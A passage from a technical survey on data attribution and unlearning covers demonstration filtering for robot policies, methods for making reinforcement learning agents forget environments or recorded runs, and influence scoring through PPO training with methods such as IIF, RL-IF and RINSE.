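| Simulated demonstrations used | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
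| None | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Random 600 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| DataMIL | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

*DataMIL* selects data using models that predict performance from the make-up of the training set, and warns that careless selection can make a policy worse. Random selection made the policy worse on Peg, but by only three attempts in 40 compared with training on the ten real demonstrations alone. CUPID did much better than random selection on Peg and CupCake, but only three attempts better on StackCube.

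### Larger robot models

Demonstrations selected using a small policy can also improve a large one. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a general robot model that takes images and written instructions, on the demonstrations that CUPID had kept for the diffusion policies. Success rose from 48% to 92% on Figure-8 and from 36% to 64% on TuckBox. Fine-tuning on the data that CUPID-Quality had kept lowered TuckBox success to 20%. Pre-training on many other tasks had not made π0 robust to bad demonstrations.

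*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the scores on π0 itself, which has billions of weights. Like K-FAC, it works with the two short vectors that are multiplied to give each layer's gradient, and it compresses them before multiplying. It also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix. For 50 simulated tasks, this cut the calculation from an estimated 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. A single ranking across all the tasks would favour those with large gradients, so *ATHENA* combines each demonstration's rank within its own task with its rank for the other tasks.

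The gains in simulation were small. The 50 tasks had 2,500 demonstrations in total, and training on all of them gave 43.4% success in familiar scenes and 15.4% in randomised ones. Removing 10% of them with ATHENA raised these rates to 44.7% and 17.7%, and removing half gave 43.4% and 17.3%. Removing demonstrations at random also helped somewhat.

Xu and colleagues also trained one model on 720 demonstrations of six real tasks, then removed a third of the data and retrained. In 150 attempts, the success rate was 60.0% with all the data and 68.0% after filtering with ATHENA, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing a random third lowered success to 50.0%, and filtering by expert ratings of quality lowered it to 47.3%, so ATHENA at least avoided the drop in success caused by other ways of removing the same amount of data.

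Filtering hurt when too little data remained. With only five or ten simulated tasks, every method that removed half of the demonstrations did worse than training on all of them. When Xu and colleagues used ATHENA's choices to train π0.5, a later model, average success rose from 41.3% to 52.5% when they removed a tenth of the data, but fell to 27.3% when they removed nine-tenths. The scores rank the demonstrations but don't determine how many to delete, so an engineer has to retrain and test after removing different amounts.

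## Trained agents made to forget an environment or a recorded run

The robot policies in the imitation case learned by copying people, and the researchers dealt with bad demonstrations by retraining without them. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the results of its own actions, often over a million steps or more, so retraining it takes a lot of computation. Some methods instead edit the agent after training. Another method prepares the network in advance so that an operator can later switch off part of what it learned.

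At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. These three and the next state make up one experience. Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on each one many times.

Such agents usually learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A common training rule moves Q(s, a) towards the target

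r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

where r is the reward just received. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best value in the next state is 10, the target is 10. A simple agent then takes whichever action has the highest value. The target depends on the network's own estimates, so an experience that changes the value of one state also changes the targets for the states that lead to it. Deleting the experience from the buffer does not undo these changes.

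### Lowering the values in one environment

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) study agents trained in several environments, such as twenty grids with obstacles in different places. The owner of one environment asks for the agent to forget it, for example because a household robot has learned the layout of their home. Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it.

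Their "decremental" method lets the agent wander at random through the environment to be forgotten and records what happens. (If the agent followed its trained policy, it would reach the goal quickly and record too few experiences.) The method then fine-tunes the network to minimise

(average of max |Q′(s, a)| over forgotten states) + (average of max |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)| over retained states)

where Q is the original value function, Q′ is the edited one, and each maximum is over the available actions. The second part keeps the values in the other environments as they were. Computing it for every state would take too long, so they use a sample.

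Ye and colleagues describe the first part as minimising reward, but the formula pushes values towards zero, which is not quite the same. If a state's four actions have values of 8, 4, 2 and 2, halving them all leaves the agent's choice unchanged. Its behaviour gets worse only when the values are so close together that their order changes. If every value were zero, the agent would have no reason to prefer any action, which fits the stated aim of making its behaviour in the forgotten environment random.

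Their other method, "poisoning", changes the environment and lets the agent learn the wrong lessons there. It might add false obstacles or move the goal. A second learning algorithm chooses the changes, and its own reward is

λ₁ × (change in the agent's policy in the forgotten environment) + λ₂ × (the agent's reward in the others)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. After each change the agent trains in the altered environment, the algorithm receives its reward, and it chooses another change. Ye and colleagues expected this method to do less damage elsewhere, because the agent gains new knowledge instead of losing old knowledge.

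### How the edited agents performed

In the grid world, where the agent must reach a target square, the decremental method raised the average number of steps in the forgotten environment from 19.3 to 55.8 and lowered the reward from −44 to −273.5. Performance changed little in most of the other environments but noticeably in a few. Poisoning gave similar results but left performance in those few environments almost unchanged. Both methods also worked in a simulated home and a 3D maze.

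Forgetting one grid out of twenty took 18.8 seconds with the decremental method and 20.2 seconds with poisoning, compared with 198.6 seconds for retraining without that grid. For ten grids out of a hundred, the times were 64.8, 73.6 and 746.3 seconds, respectively.

Ye and colleagues also built a film recommender in which each user counts as one environment, then made it forget one user.

| Recommender | Accuracy, forgotten user | Accuracy, other users |
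|---|---|---|
| Before | 92.07% | 91.52% |
| Decremental | 68.63% | 90.89% |
| Poisoning | 64.41% | 91.43% |

Ye and colleagues' privacy test, environment inference, tries to reconstruct an environment from the agent's behaviour in it. A genetic algorithm starts with random guesses about how the environment responds to actions, then repeatedly combines and alters the guesses that best explain the agent's behaviour. On a grid of 25 squares, it reconstructed 50% of the layout before the decremental edit and 20% after. They give no figure for an agent retrained without the grid, so it is unclear how far the 50% should have fallen.

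### A retrained agent does not fail

The main objection to this definition of forgetting comes from Ye and colleagues' own comparison. They retrained an agent without the environment to be forgotten, then tested it there. In all three navigation tasks, it did almost as well as the original agent because it had learned general rules in the other environments, such as avoiding obstacles and heading straight for the target. The original agent's performance was therefore already close to the retrained agent's, and the edit that nearly tripled the number of steps made the two less similar.

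Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unlearning differs from the usual one and that other definitions might give different results. They argue that the meaning of forgetting depends on the application, and that a person who has forgotten a place takes longer to find things in it. They reject ordinary retraining as a standard because it doesn't lower performance. For comparison, they also retrained an agent with the loss reversed on experiences from the forgotten environment. That agent performed badly there, but it had trained on the data whose influence was supposed to be removed.

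The comparison with human memory supports the objection at least as well. Someone who has forgotten a building can still walk around the furniture and read the signs, much like a first-time visitor, but the edited agent does worse than a first-time visitor. Ye and colleagues found that edited agents still performed well in five environments the agents had never seen. An environment where the agent does unusually badly therefore stands out, and an observer could guess that its owner had asked for deletion.

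A related worry is that an attacker who knows the agent has learned to avoid reward could work backwards to the environment's layout. Ye and colleagues reply that randomness in the edited agent's actions would obscure the layout. That may protect the details of the environment, but it doesn't hide that someone made the agent forget it.

Forcing an agent to fail can also be dangerous. In a simulated aircraft-landing task, the edited agents hit obstacles three times as often as before, and Ye and colleagues advise extreme caution in such settings. An agent retrained without one landing site would presumably still avoid obstacles.

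An attacker can also exploit this definition. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, describe an attacker who makes a near-copy of someone else's environment, gets it into the agent's training, then asks for the copy to be forgotten. Because the two environments are alike, making the agent fail in the copy can make it fail in the original too. Retraining without the copy would leave the agent's performance in the original largely intact, since the original would still be in the training data.

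### Forgetting recorded runs

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded runs, sometimes because trial and error would be unsafe. A hospital, for example, might train an agent on records of past care to recommend treatments. Poisoning the environment isn't possible here, because the agent has no access to it during training.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TRAJDELETER*, propose a method for making an offline agent forget chosen runs. In its forgetting phase, the method changes the policy to maximise

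(average value in states from the retained runs) − λ × (average value in states from the forgotten runs)

where λ, which they set to 1, balances the two parts. The update uses each action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy might take in that state. Suppose that three equally likely actions have values of 10, 8 and 6, so their advantages are 2, 0 and −2. In a state from a retained run, the update makes the first action more probable and the third less probable. In a state from a forgotten run, it does the reverse. Meanwhile, the value function keeps training on all the runs, including the forgotten ones, to keep up with the changing policy.

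These opposing aims can make training unstable, so a convergence phase follows. It uses only the retained runs and minimises the average difference between the edited and original value functions on them:

average of |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)| over the retained runs

It also updates the policy to favour actions with a positive advantage in these runs. The original value function partly reflects the forgotten runs, so in principle this phase could bring back some of their influence.

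Gong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, which have to move forward as fast as possible. They trained agents with six offline algorithms and deleted 1% or 5% of the data. The forgetting phase took 8,000 steps and the convergence phase took 2,000, compared with a million for retraining. The two phases together took less than four minutes, while retraining took more than three hours.

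### Checking whether a run is forgotten

Gong and colleagues built TrajAuditor to test whether an agent has forgotten a run. It briefly fine-tunes the original agent on the full dataset five times to produce five agents that have certainly trained on the run. For each state in the run, it records the value that each agent assigns to its own chosen action. It repeats this four times with slightly altered states, which gives twenty lists of values. If the edited agent's list is a statistical outlier from these twenty, the tool counts the run as forgotten.

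The table shows the share of deleted runs that the tool still classified as training data, averaged over the six algorithms. "Random rewards" means fine-tuning after replacing the rewards in the deleted runs with random numbers.

| Robot and share deleted | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Random rewards | TrajDeleter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1% | 1.6% | 74.4% | 61.4% | 6.8% |
| Hopper, 5% | 3.7% | 73.2% | 41.8% | 7.9% |
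| Half-Cheetah, 1% | 0.0% | 52.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| Half-Cheetah, 5% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 18.8% | 0.6% |
| Walker2D, 1% | 1.5% | 62.4% | 49.2% | 8.6% |
| Walker2D, 5% | 2.3% | 57.8% | 17.1% | 10.3% |

The edited agents also performed about as well as the retrained agents. Their average return, the total reward in a run, differed by 2.2% on Hopper, 0.9% on Half-Cheetah and 1.6% on Walker2D. Leaving out the convergence phase lowered the return on Hopper by an average of about 1,300 points but slightly raised the return on Half-Cheetah.

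Nearly all of the remaining failures came from one algorithm, PLAS-P. On Hopper and Walker2D, the tool still classified between 40% and 61% of the deleted runs as training data for these agents. TrajDeleter itself probably failed in these cases. Gong and colleagues suggest that the tool may be to blame, because it recognised only 54% of the true training runs for PLAS-P on Hopper, but missing training data would make forgetting look more complete. The tool also worked normally on retrained PLAS-P agents for Walker2D, where it classified under 5% of the deleted runs as training data.

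The low percentages for the other algorithms are weaker evidence of forgetting than they seem. The tool checks only whether the edited agent's values differ from those of agents trained on the run, not whether they match those of an agent trained without it. TrajDeleter lowers these values directly, so it can pass the check by lowering them far too much, just as gradient ascent can raise the loss on a forgotten example too far.

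Gong and colleagues' formal goal is an agent that behaves as if it had trained without the deleted runs, but they also borrow Ye and colleagues' idea that forgetting means doing worse. These goals conflict here because the same policies produced the deleted and retained runs. A retrained agent should therefore handle both about equally well, as with images deleted at random. Gong and colleagues also found that an agent's loss barely differed between runs it had trained on and runs it hadn't, which supports this.

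This similarity also makes the high returns puzzling. An agent that chose poor actions in the forgotten states should stumble often, because it meets similar states whenever it walks. Perhaps the edit mainly changes the value function, which the tool examines, and has little lasting effect on actions. Directly comparing the edited and retrained agents' actions in the forgotten states would help settle this.

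### Experience that an operator can switch off

In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) control which parts of the network each experience can change during training, so that its influence can be removed later. They do this to estimate how experiences affect the agent without retraining it for each one. Training takes about as many steps as there are experiences in the buffer, so measuring every leave-one-out effect by retraining would take roughly the square of that number of steps.

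Their method, PIToD, gives each experience a random mask, a list of zeros and ones that selects about half of the network. Training on that experience uses and updates only the selected half. To estimate how the agent would behave without the experience, they flip the mask and run the other half:

influence = (performance with the flipped mask) − (performance of the whole network)

A positive influence on the return means the agent does better without the experience. The operator can then remove the experience without further training by keeping the flipped mask.

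Hiraoka and colleagues made two changes to get this to work. A single experience had too little effect to matter, so they gave each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences a shared mask. Masking individual weights also harmed learning, so they built the policy and the value function from 20 small networks each and masked whole networks instead. For instance, one group might train networks 1 to 10, and switching those off would leave networks 11 to 20.

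For a simulated humanoid, PIToD took about a day and a half, while leave-one-out retraining would have taken an estimated 462 days. That retraining was not run, so PIToD's influence estimates could not be compared with true leave-one-out effects. An easier check was whether the half of the network trained on a group of experiences fits that group better than the other half does. For the value function, it did so for more than 90% of experiences, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For the policy, the figure ranged from more than 70% to more than 90%, depending on the robot.

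### Repairing agents that had learned badly

Hiraoka and colleagues then used PIToD to repair agents. They trained ten agents per task, tried switching off each group of experiences, and kept the mask that gave the highest return. This raised the average return of the two worst Hopper agents from about 1,000 to over 3,000, and also clearly helped the worst Walker2d agents. Some of the harmful experiences showed the robot stumbling or falling.

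Switching off groups also improved the value function, which had predicted returns with large errors in the humanoid task. In the two agents with the largest errors, choosing the mask that reduced the error most lowered the average relative error from about 30 to about 20.

The search for the best mask needs test runs totalling up to three million steps, which would be impractical on a real robot. The improvement also may not come from removing the influence of any particular experience. By the end of training, a Hopper agent has about 125 groups, so the search compares about 125 random halves of the same 20 networks. If some of those networks had learned badly, the best half would probably beat the whole anyway. Testing random halves that don't correspond to any group would separate the two explanations, but Hiraoka and colleagues don't report such a test.

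In a further experiment, Hiraoka and colleagues knew which experiences were bad because they had corrupted them. Halfway through training, they gave agents in eight other tasks 5,000 experiences with the reward reversed and multiplied by 100. In seven of the eight tasks, PIToD correctly identified this group as having a strong influence on the value function's training. Switching off groups raised returns, most clearly for a swimming fish, and reduced prediction errors in six tasks. Oddly, PIToD estimated that the corrupted group made the value function's predictions more accurate, so the errors must often have fallen because other groups were removed. The researchers suggest that the corrupted rewards had interfered with learning from those groups.

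PIToD does not force the agent to fail, but its removal is incomplete. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that a group cannot affect the networks outside its mask, but their proof assumes that each masked half depends almost entirely on its own group. In fact, two random masks overlap by about half, so networks that learned from the deleted group help set the targets for other groups, and those groups train the networks that remain. Because of this overlap, switching off one group also discards about half of the networks trained on any other group.

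The method must be set up before training starts, and it can make the agent learn less well. Ye and colleagues' methods and TrajDeleter work on agents trained normally.

### A guarantee for small problems

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their method matches the retrained reference. They consider a system that serves one user per episode and learns from each. When a user asks for deletion, the system must produce each possible result with the same probability as if a fixed dummy user had taken that person's place from the start. This corresponds to the untraining inequality with ε and δ both zero. The system keeps general skills learned from other users, so it does not have to serve the deleted user badly.

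The algorithm keeps a table of how often each action in each state led to each result, and adds random noise to the counts before using them. Suppose a count is 10 and the noise is 0.7, so the algorithm uses 10.7. Without the deleted user, the count would be 9, and noise of 1.7 would have given the same 10.7. If the noise is usually much larger than these values, 0.7 and 1.7 are almost equally likely, so the algorithm can usually keep its existing results. Occasionally it has to reject them and retrain, just often enough that the probabilities of the final results exactly match those of training without the user's data.

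A setting ρ limits how much one user can change the probabilities of the results. The expected cost of a deletion, as a fraction of retraining, is about

ρ × √(ln T)

where T is the number of episodes. With a million episodes and ρ at 0.01, this is about 4%. A smaller ρ makes deletion cheaper but requires more noise, so the system learns more slowly. Nguyen-Tang and Arora measure this by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best possible policy. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret grows at most as fast as

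H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 S²A/ρ

apart from logarithmic factors. Only the last term depends on ρ, and it does not grow with the number of episodes, so its share of the total shrinks as the system serves more users. They also prove that no algorithm with the same limit ρ can avoid a cost of at least HSA/ρ.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that Ye and colleagues' methods remove whole environments and come with no guarantee. Their own guarantee covers only problems small enough to represent in a table, which excludes the neural networks in the other experiments. Even their example of a shop's recommender can be too large. If the state is the last three items a customer chose from a catalogue of 1,000, there are a billion states, and the regret bound contains the square of the number of states.

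The definition also treats each user as a complete record of how that person would respond to any sequence of recommendations. Without the deleted user, the system might have shown later customers different products, and the retrained reference includes their responses to those products. A real shop has records only of how customers responded to the products it showed them.

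## Agents that generate their own training data: tracing influence through PPO

An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own training data. Without one of its experiences, it might have acted differently afterwards and so had different experiences. Deleting the record of an experience therefore doesn't give the history that the agent would have had without that experience. One workaround is to keep the rest of the history fixed and work out what the agent would have learned from it.

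### Replaying a driving log without the accidents

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the full task, the car follows a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who usually crosses the road. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent picks a steering direction and whether to accelerate, coast or brake. It reduces each situation to seven coarse features, such as speed and position in the lane, and uses a table rather than a neural network to store a value for every action in every situation. It updates these values with Q-learning, the training rule from the previous case.

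The program logs every update. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained table exactly, so the researchers can leave out any set of updates and calculate the result without approximation.

An update counts as a bad experience if it records a safety event. The agent loses 100 points for leaving the road, which ends the episode, and 1 point for smaller hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to slow down for the pedestrian. In the full task, 75,614 of the 344,627 updates (22%) were bad experiences. The researchers compared the trained agent with one whose training was replayed without these updates and another whose training kept the updates but not their penalties. Training had six stages, each starting from the table that the previous stage produced, and the edits affected only one stage at a time. The results table shows how many of 40 test starts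 ended at the goal.

| Training stage | Full log | Without bad experiences | Without their penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the records of accidents also removed the caution the car had learned from them. Deleting a clumsy demonstration can help a robot trained by imitation, which would otherwise learn to repeat it, but a reinforcement learning agent needs some record of what went wrong.

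A smaller test shows how the caution disappears. An agent has to walk past a cliff, losing points with every step and many more if it falls, and all values in its table start at zero. If the replay leaves out the falls, the value of stepping off the cliff stays at zero, which is better than the value of any safe route. The agent then falls repeatedly until its time runs out. Removing only the penalties can do even more harm, because the car in the full task still learns that cutting a corner moved it some way along the route. When the penalties were removed, all 40 of the car's failures were departures from the road.

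Irfan and colleagues also traced single decisions. Near one junction, the trained car assigned braking and steering left a value 6.14 higher than driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, it had driven straight on in the same situation and left the road. Skipping the update from that attempt put driving straight on ahead by 1.49, while removing only the update's penalty kept braking ahead by 0.48. The researchers also studied 47 decisions made shortly before an edited car failed. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences, with a median size of one, made the trained car choose the failing car's action.

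These results come from one simple agent, with one training run per stage. Many of its choices in the full task were near ties, which makes them easy to reverse. Irfan and colleagues also did not delete an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the fall from 33 to 0 may come from deleting a fifth of the log. This is less of a concern for the version that kept every update and removed only the penalties.

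Replay also does not model how exploration would have changed. A car trained without penalties would have left the road more often and in different places. A car that forgot one accident during training might soon have had another and learned the same behaviour from it.

### How PPO learns from a round of data

Large agents usually need neural networks, and many developers train these networks, including language models that learn from human feedback, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round of PPO, the current policy acts for a while and the program stores its experiences in a buffer. The program then makes several passes over the buffer to update the policy, and discards the buffer before the next round. Each recorded experience therefore changes the weights directly and, through the updated policy, the data in later buffers.

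Each record contains an estimate of the action's advantage over the policy's usual choice, written Â. PPO compares the action's current probability with its probability when the policy collected the record:

ratio = new probability / old probability

It then maximises

average of min(ratio × Â, clipped ratio × Â)

where clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and an action with probability 0.5 has an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2 and an objective of 2.4. Raising it to 0.7 would give 2.8, but the clip holds the objective at 2.4, so there is no gain from going further. This stops one buffer from changing the policy too much.

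Another version of PPO drops the clip and subtracts a penalty instead:

average of (ratio × Â − β × KL divergence from the old policy)

The penalty grows smoothly as the policy changes, which makes this version better suited to methods that rely on derivatives.

### Scoring the records in one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of changing data by analysing one round at a time. The buffer is fixed within a round, so TracIn can score each record by summing over the updates that used it.

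They define two targets. The first measures the policy's tendency to take a particular action a in state s:

f = log π(a|s)

The second stands in for the expected return:

f = average of log π(a|s) × Â over the buffer

This target rises when actions with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages become less probable. It is close to the target that CUPID uses for robot demonstrations, but it uses an advantage for each action instead of one result for the whole run. The training buffer serves as the test set, so the agent doesn't have to collect extra data.

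At the start of a round, the ratio is still 1, so a record's gradient is Â × ∇log π(a|s), and the target's gradient is the average of this quantity over the buffer. A record's return score is positive if it pushes the policy in the same direction as the buffer as a whole. Suppose the policy has one weight and the buffer holds three records of the same action in the same state, with advantages of 2, 1 and −1. If ∇log π is 0.5, their gradients are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which average 0.33. Multiplying each gradient by this average gives scores of 0.33, 0.17 and −0.17. The third record looks harmful because it pushes the weight in the opposite direction to the average.

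The most harmful records in Hu and colleagues' tests had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where an agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes, these records included moves away from the goal with positive estimates and moves towards it with negative ones. The researchers estimated the true advantages by averaging over many runs, and found that many of the harmful records' original estimates had the wrong sign and a large error.

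Scores for the action target showed how a simulated car learned to slow down behind other vehicles. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later they came mostly from similar situations, with another vehicle close in front. Once the habit had settled, most scores were near zero and the ranking was largely noise. Scores from the last rounds of training would therefore be a poor guide to which records produced the habit in a finished agent.

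Deleting the records with negative return scores and repeating the round usually gave a better policy, while deleting a similar number at random usually gave a worse one. The scores became unreliable in a round where ordinary PPO made the agent worse. We would expect this if the scores measure agreement with the rest of the buffer, because the buffer was misleading in that round.

### Filtering every round

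Hu and colleagues turned this into a training method called iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). In each round, IIF scores the records in the buffer, deletes some of those with negative scores, trains on the rest and collects new data with the improved policy. To save time, it computes the scores only once per round, using the weights from the start of the round.

On six tasks, IIF matched ordinary PPO's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds and reached PPO's best result in 29% to 72% less time. It usually ended with a better policy. Filtering at random did worse than no filtering, so the gains don't come from training on less data. However, Hu and colleagues tried deleting several different shares of the data for each task and reported the best result, which favours their method.

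Deleting every record with a negative score often worked less well than deleting only some of them. In LunarLander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft, deleting an eighth of the negative records saved 28% of the rounds on average, but deleting all of them saved only 9%. The agent may still learn something useful from a record that opposes the average, and the effects of separate records don't simply add up.

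Deleting records based directly on the error in their advantage estimates worked as well as IIF in FrozenLake, where the agent visits the same states often enough to check the estimates. In a larger grid world, this method did worse than ordinary PPO, perhaps because the checks were too noisy.

They then used IIF to make a language model less toxic. The model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights, continued prompts from a collection of toxic text, and a classifier rewarded harmless continuations. IIF deleted about half of the continuations in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It needed about a third as many rounds and a sixth as much time as ordinary PPO to match its performance.

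IIF's scores measure a record's effect only until the end of the round, leaving out its effect on later updates and on the data the agent collects next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores therefore have no clear interpretation as the effect of deleting a record.

### RL-IF: following a record into later rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the leave-one-out effect over several rounds. It is how much a target differs at the end if one update omits a record and training then continues, with the changed policy collecting its own data. If PPO uses a record ten times in a round, each use has its own effect.

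A record's long-term effect can differ greatly from its immediate one. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful in the round where PPO used them but helped the agent several rounds later. Local scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

RL-IF estimates the long-term effect without retraining. Let g be the loss gradient on the record, η the step size and b the number of records in the update. (The loss is the negative of the PPO objective, so training lowers it.) Taking the record out of one update leaves the weights shifted by

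Δ = (η/b) g

The later updates then change this shift. Suppose first that they use the same data as before. Starting from slightly different weights changes the average gradient by about HΔ, where H is the average Hessian on the records in that update. The shift after the update is therefore

Δ_new = (I − ηH) Δ

Liu and colleagues call this the optimisation effect. The shift shrinks where the loss curves upwards, because training pulls the two sets of weights together, and grows where the loss curves downwards.

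From the next round on, the data also changes, because the policy that collects it has slightly different weights. Let Δ_start be the shift at the beginning of that round. It changes the log-probability of an action by about ∇log π(a|s)ᵀΔ_start, so records of that action become more or less common. Adding up the effect on the average gradient gives a second term:

Δ_new = (I − ηH) Δ − ηM Δ_start

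M = average of (loss gradient on a record) × ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ

This is the sampling effect. It is zero in the round where the record was removed, because the agent had already collected that round's data. The formula is incomplete in practice because it accounts for changes in how often the agent takes an action in a given state, but not for how those changes affect which states it reaches.

For example, suppose a policy has one weight, a step size of 0.1, a curvature of 2 and an M of 0.5, and removing a record leaves a shift of 0.1 at the start of the next round. The optimisation effect alone reduces the shift to 0.08 after one update and 0.064 after two. Both effects together reduce it to 0.075 and then 0.055. TracIn ignores both the optimisation and sampling effects, which amounts to leaving the shift at 0.1.

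A record's final score is the inner product of its last Δ with the gradient of the target. Liu and colleagues use the return target from *A Snapshot of Influence*, but calculate it with the policy and data from the end of the period. Tracking a separate Δ for every record would take too long, so the program propagates the target's gradient backwards through the saved updates, which gives all the records' scores in one pass.

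If the data stayed fixed and training converged on a bowl-shaped loss, adding up the shifts from every use of an example would give about H⁻¹g/n, the influence function's estimate for deleting that example. Here n is the number of examples, and it appears because H is an average rather than the total used in the linear case. PPO has neither fixed data nor a single minimum, so RL-IF follows the updates that took place.

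### How well the scores predict retraining

Removing one record usually changes a policy much less than chance does, so Liu and colleagues tested the scores on groups of records. They trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two rounds, then chose 100 random groups of 4,096 records. They removed each group in turn and retrained 32 times, letting each changed policy collect its own later data. The table shows the rank correlation between the groups' total scores and the average effects of removing them.

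| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but its correlations were very weak. With a correlation of 0.2 and roughly normal distributions, comparing the scores of two random groups would correctly identify the one with the larger effect only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Koh and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9 or higher for linear classifiers.

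The test itself may be partly responsible. Random groups of this size contain much the same mix of records, so their true effects may differ little, and an average of 32 training runs still contains some noise. Even a perfect score may therefore reach a correlation well below 1. Another test avoided this source of noise by keeping the later data fixed. In that test, RL-IF agreed closely with retraining and got worse only slowly over five rounds, while TracIn agreed well for one round but not for longer periods.

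Adding the sampling effect made almost no difference for the two robots. Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays small relative to the optimisation effect under certain conditions on the loss and with step sizes that shrink from round to round. But it did matter in FrozenLake, where they estimated the effects of removing single records over two rounds. The correlation was 0.69 when the estimate included both effects, 0.46 with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 with TracIn. The figures of 0.46 and 0.54 are too uncertain to rank, but RL-IF clearly lost its advantage over TracIn without the sampling effect. The step size in FrozenLake was 50 times as large as for the robots, so each record could change the next round's policy more.

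A record's value also depends on the learning algorithm. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a small linear control problem with 50 recorded runs, measuring each run's value by its average contribution to many subsets of the data. Under a basic policy-gradient method, runs that revealed more about the system tended to be less valuable (correlation −0.38), apparently because noisier runs helped the controller escape poor solutions. Rescaling the inputs to steady the updates reversed the relationship (+0.29). Deleting the lowest-valued fifth of the runs lowered the return from about −16,000 to −222,000, while deleting a random fifth lowered it only to −37,000. A valuation that is reasonable for one question can therefore be worse than random selection for choosing what to delete.

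### RINSE: filtering over several rounds

RINSE is the filtering method that Liu and colleagues built on RL-IF. It first trains the agent normally for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if performance falls, and saves the data. It then scores all the records from these rounds and deletes some of the harmful ones, in most tasks the worst tenth. Finally, it restores the starting weights and retrains on the remaining records. The retrained agent becomes the starting point for the next group of rounds. RINSE uses only the optimisation effect, which takes less computation.

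The table shows how much data and time IIF and RINSE needed to match ordinary PPO's performance, as a percentage of what PPO needed. Each figure is an average over three performance levels (90%, 95% and 100% of PPO's best) and three training runs.

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
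| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

Liu and colleagues report that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average (the figures in the table average about 44%). This is useful on a real robot, where collecting data is slow and causes wear. RINSE saves less time, because scoring the records and training twice make each round take 62% to 128% longer. It was slower than ordinary PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, and also on Hopper when the researchers counted only the time to reach PPO's best performance.

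RINSE also reached the highest reward on every task. The largest gain was on Ant, where it reached 1,643, compared with 734 for ordinary PPO, although the standard error of RINSE's result is 409.

Scores with correlations of about 0.2 can help this much partly because RINSE does not have to rank random groups. It deletes the records with the worst scores, which should differ from the rest much more than one random group differs from another. It also repeats the filtering every few rounds, so a small advantage each time can add up.

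Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-Neo, using groups of two rounds and a Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. They prompted the model with 200 toxic comments and scored its output with a different classifier from the one that gave the rewards. RINSE took about 1.5 times as long per step as ordinary training, but overall it reached the same toxicity level more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as IIF. At equal toxicity, its text was at least as fluent and varied as the ordinary model's, so the model had not just learned to produce nonsense.

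The comparison with IIF is less favourable to RINSE than it seems. Hu and colleagues had deleted all the continuations with negative scores, about half of the data, and much of their saving came from training on half as much. Liu and colleagues deleted 10% of the data for both methods, which makes the comparison of the scores fairer but removes most of IIF's saving.

### Two meanings of "without this experience"

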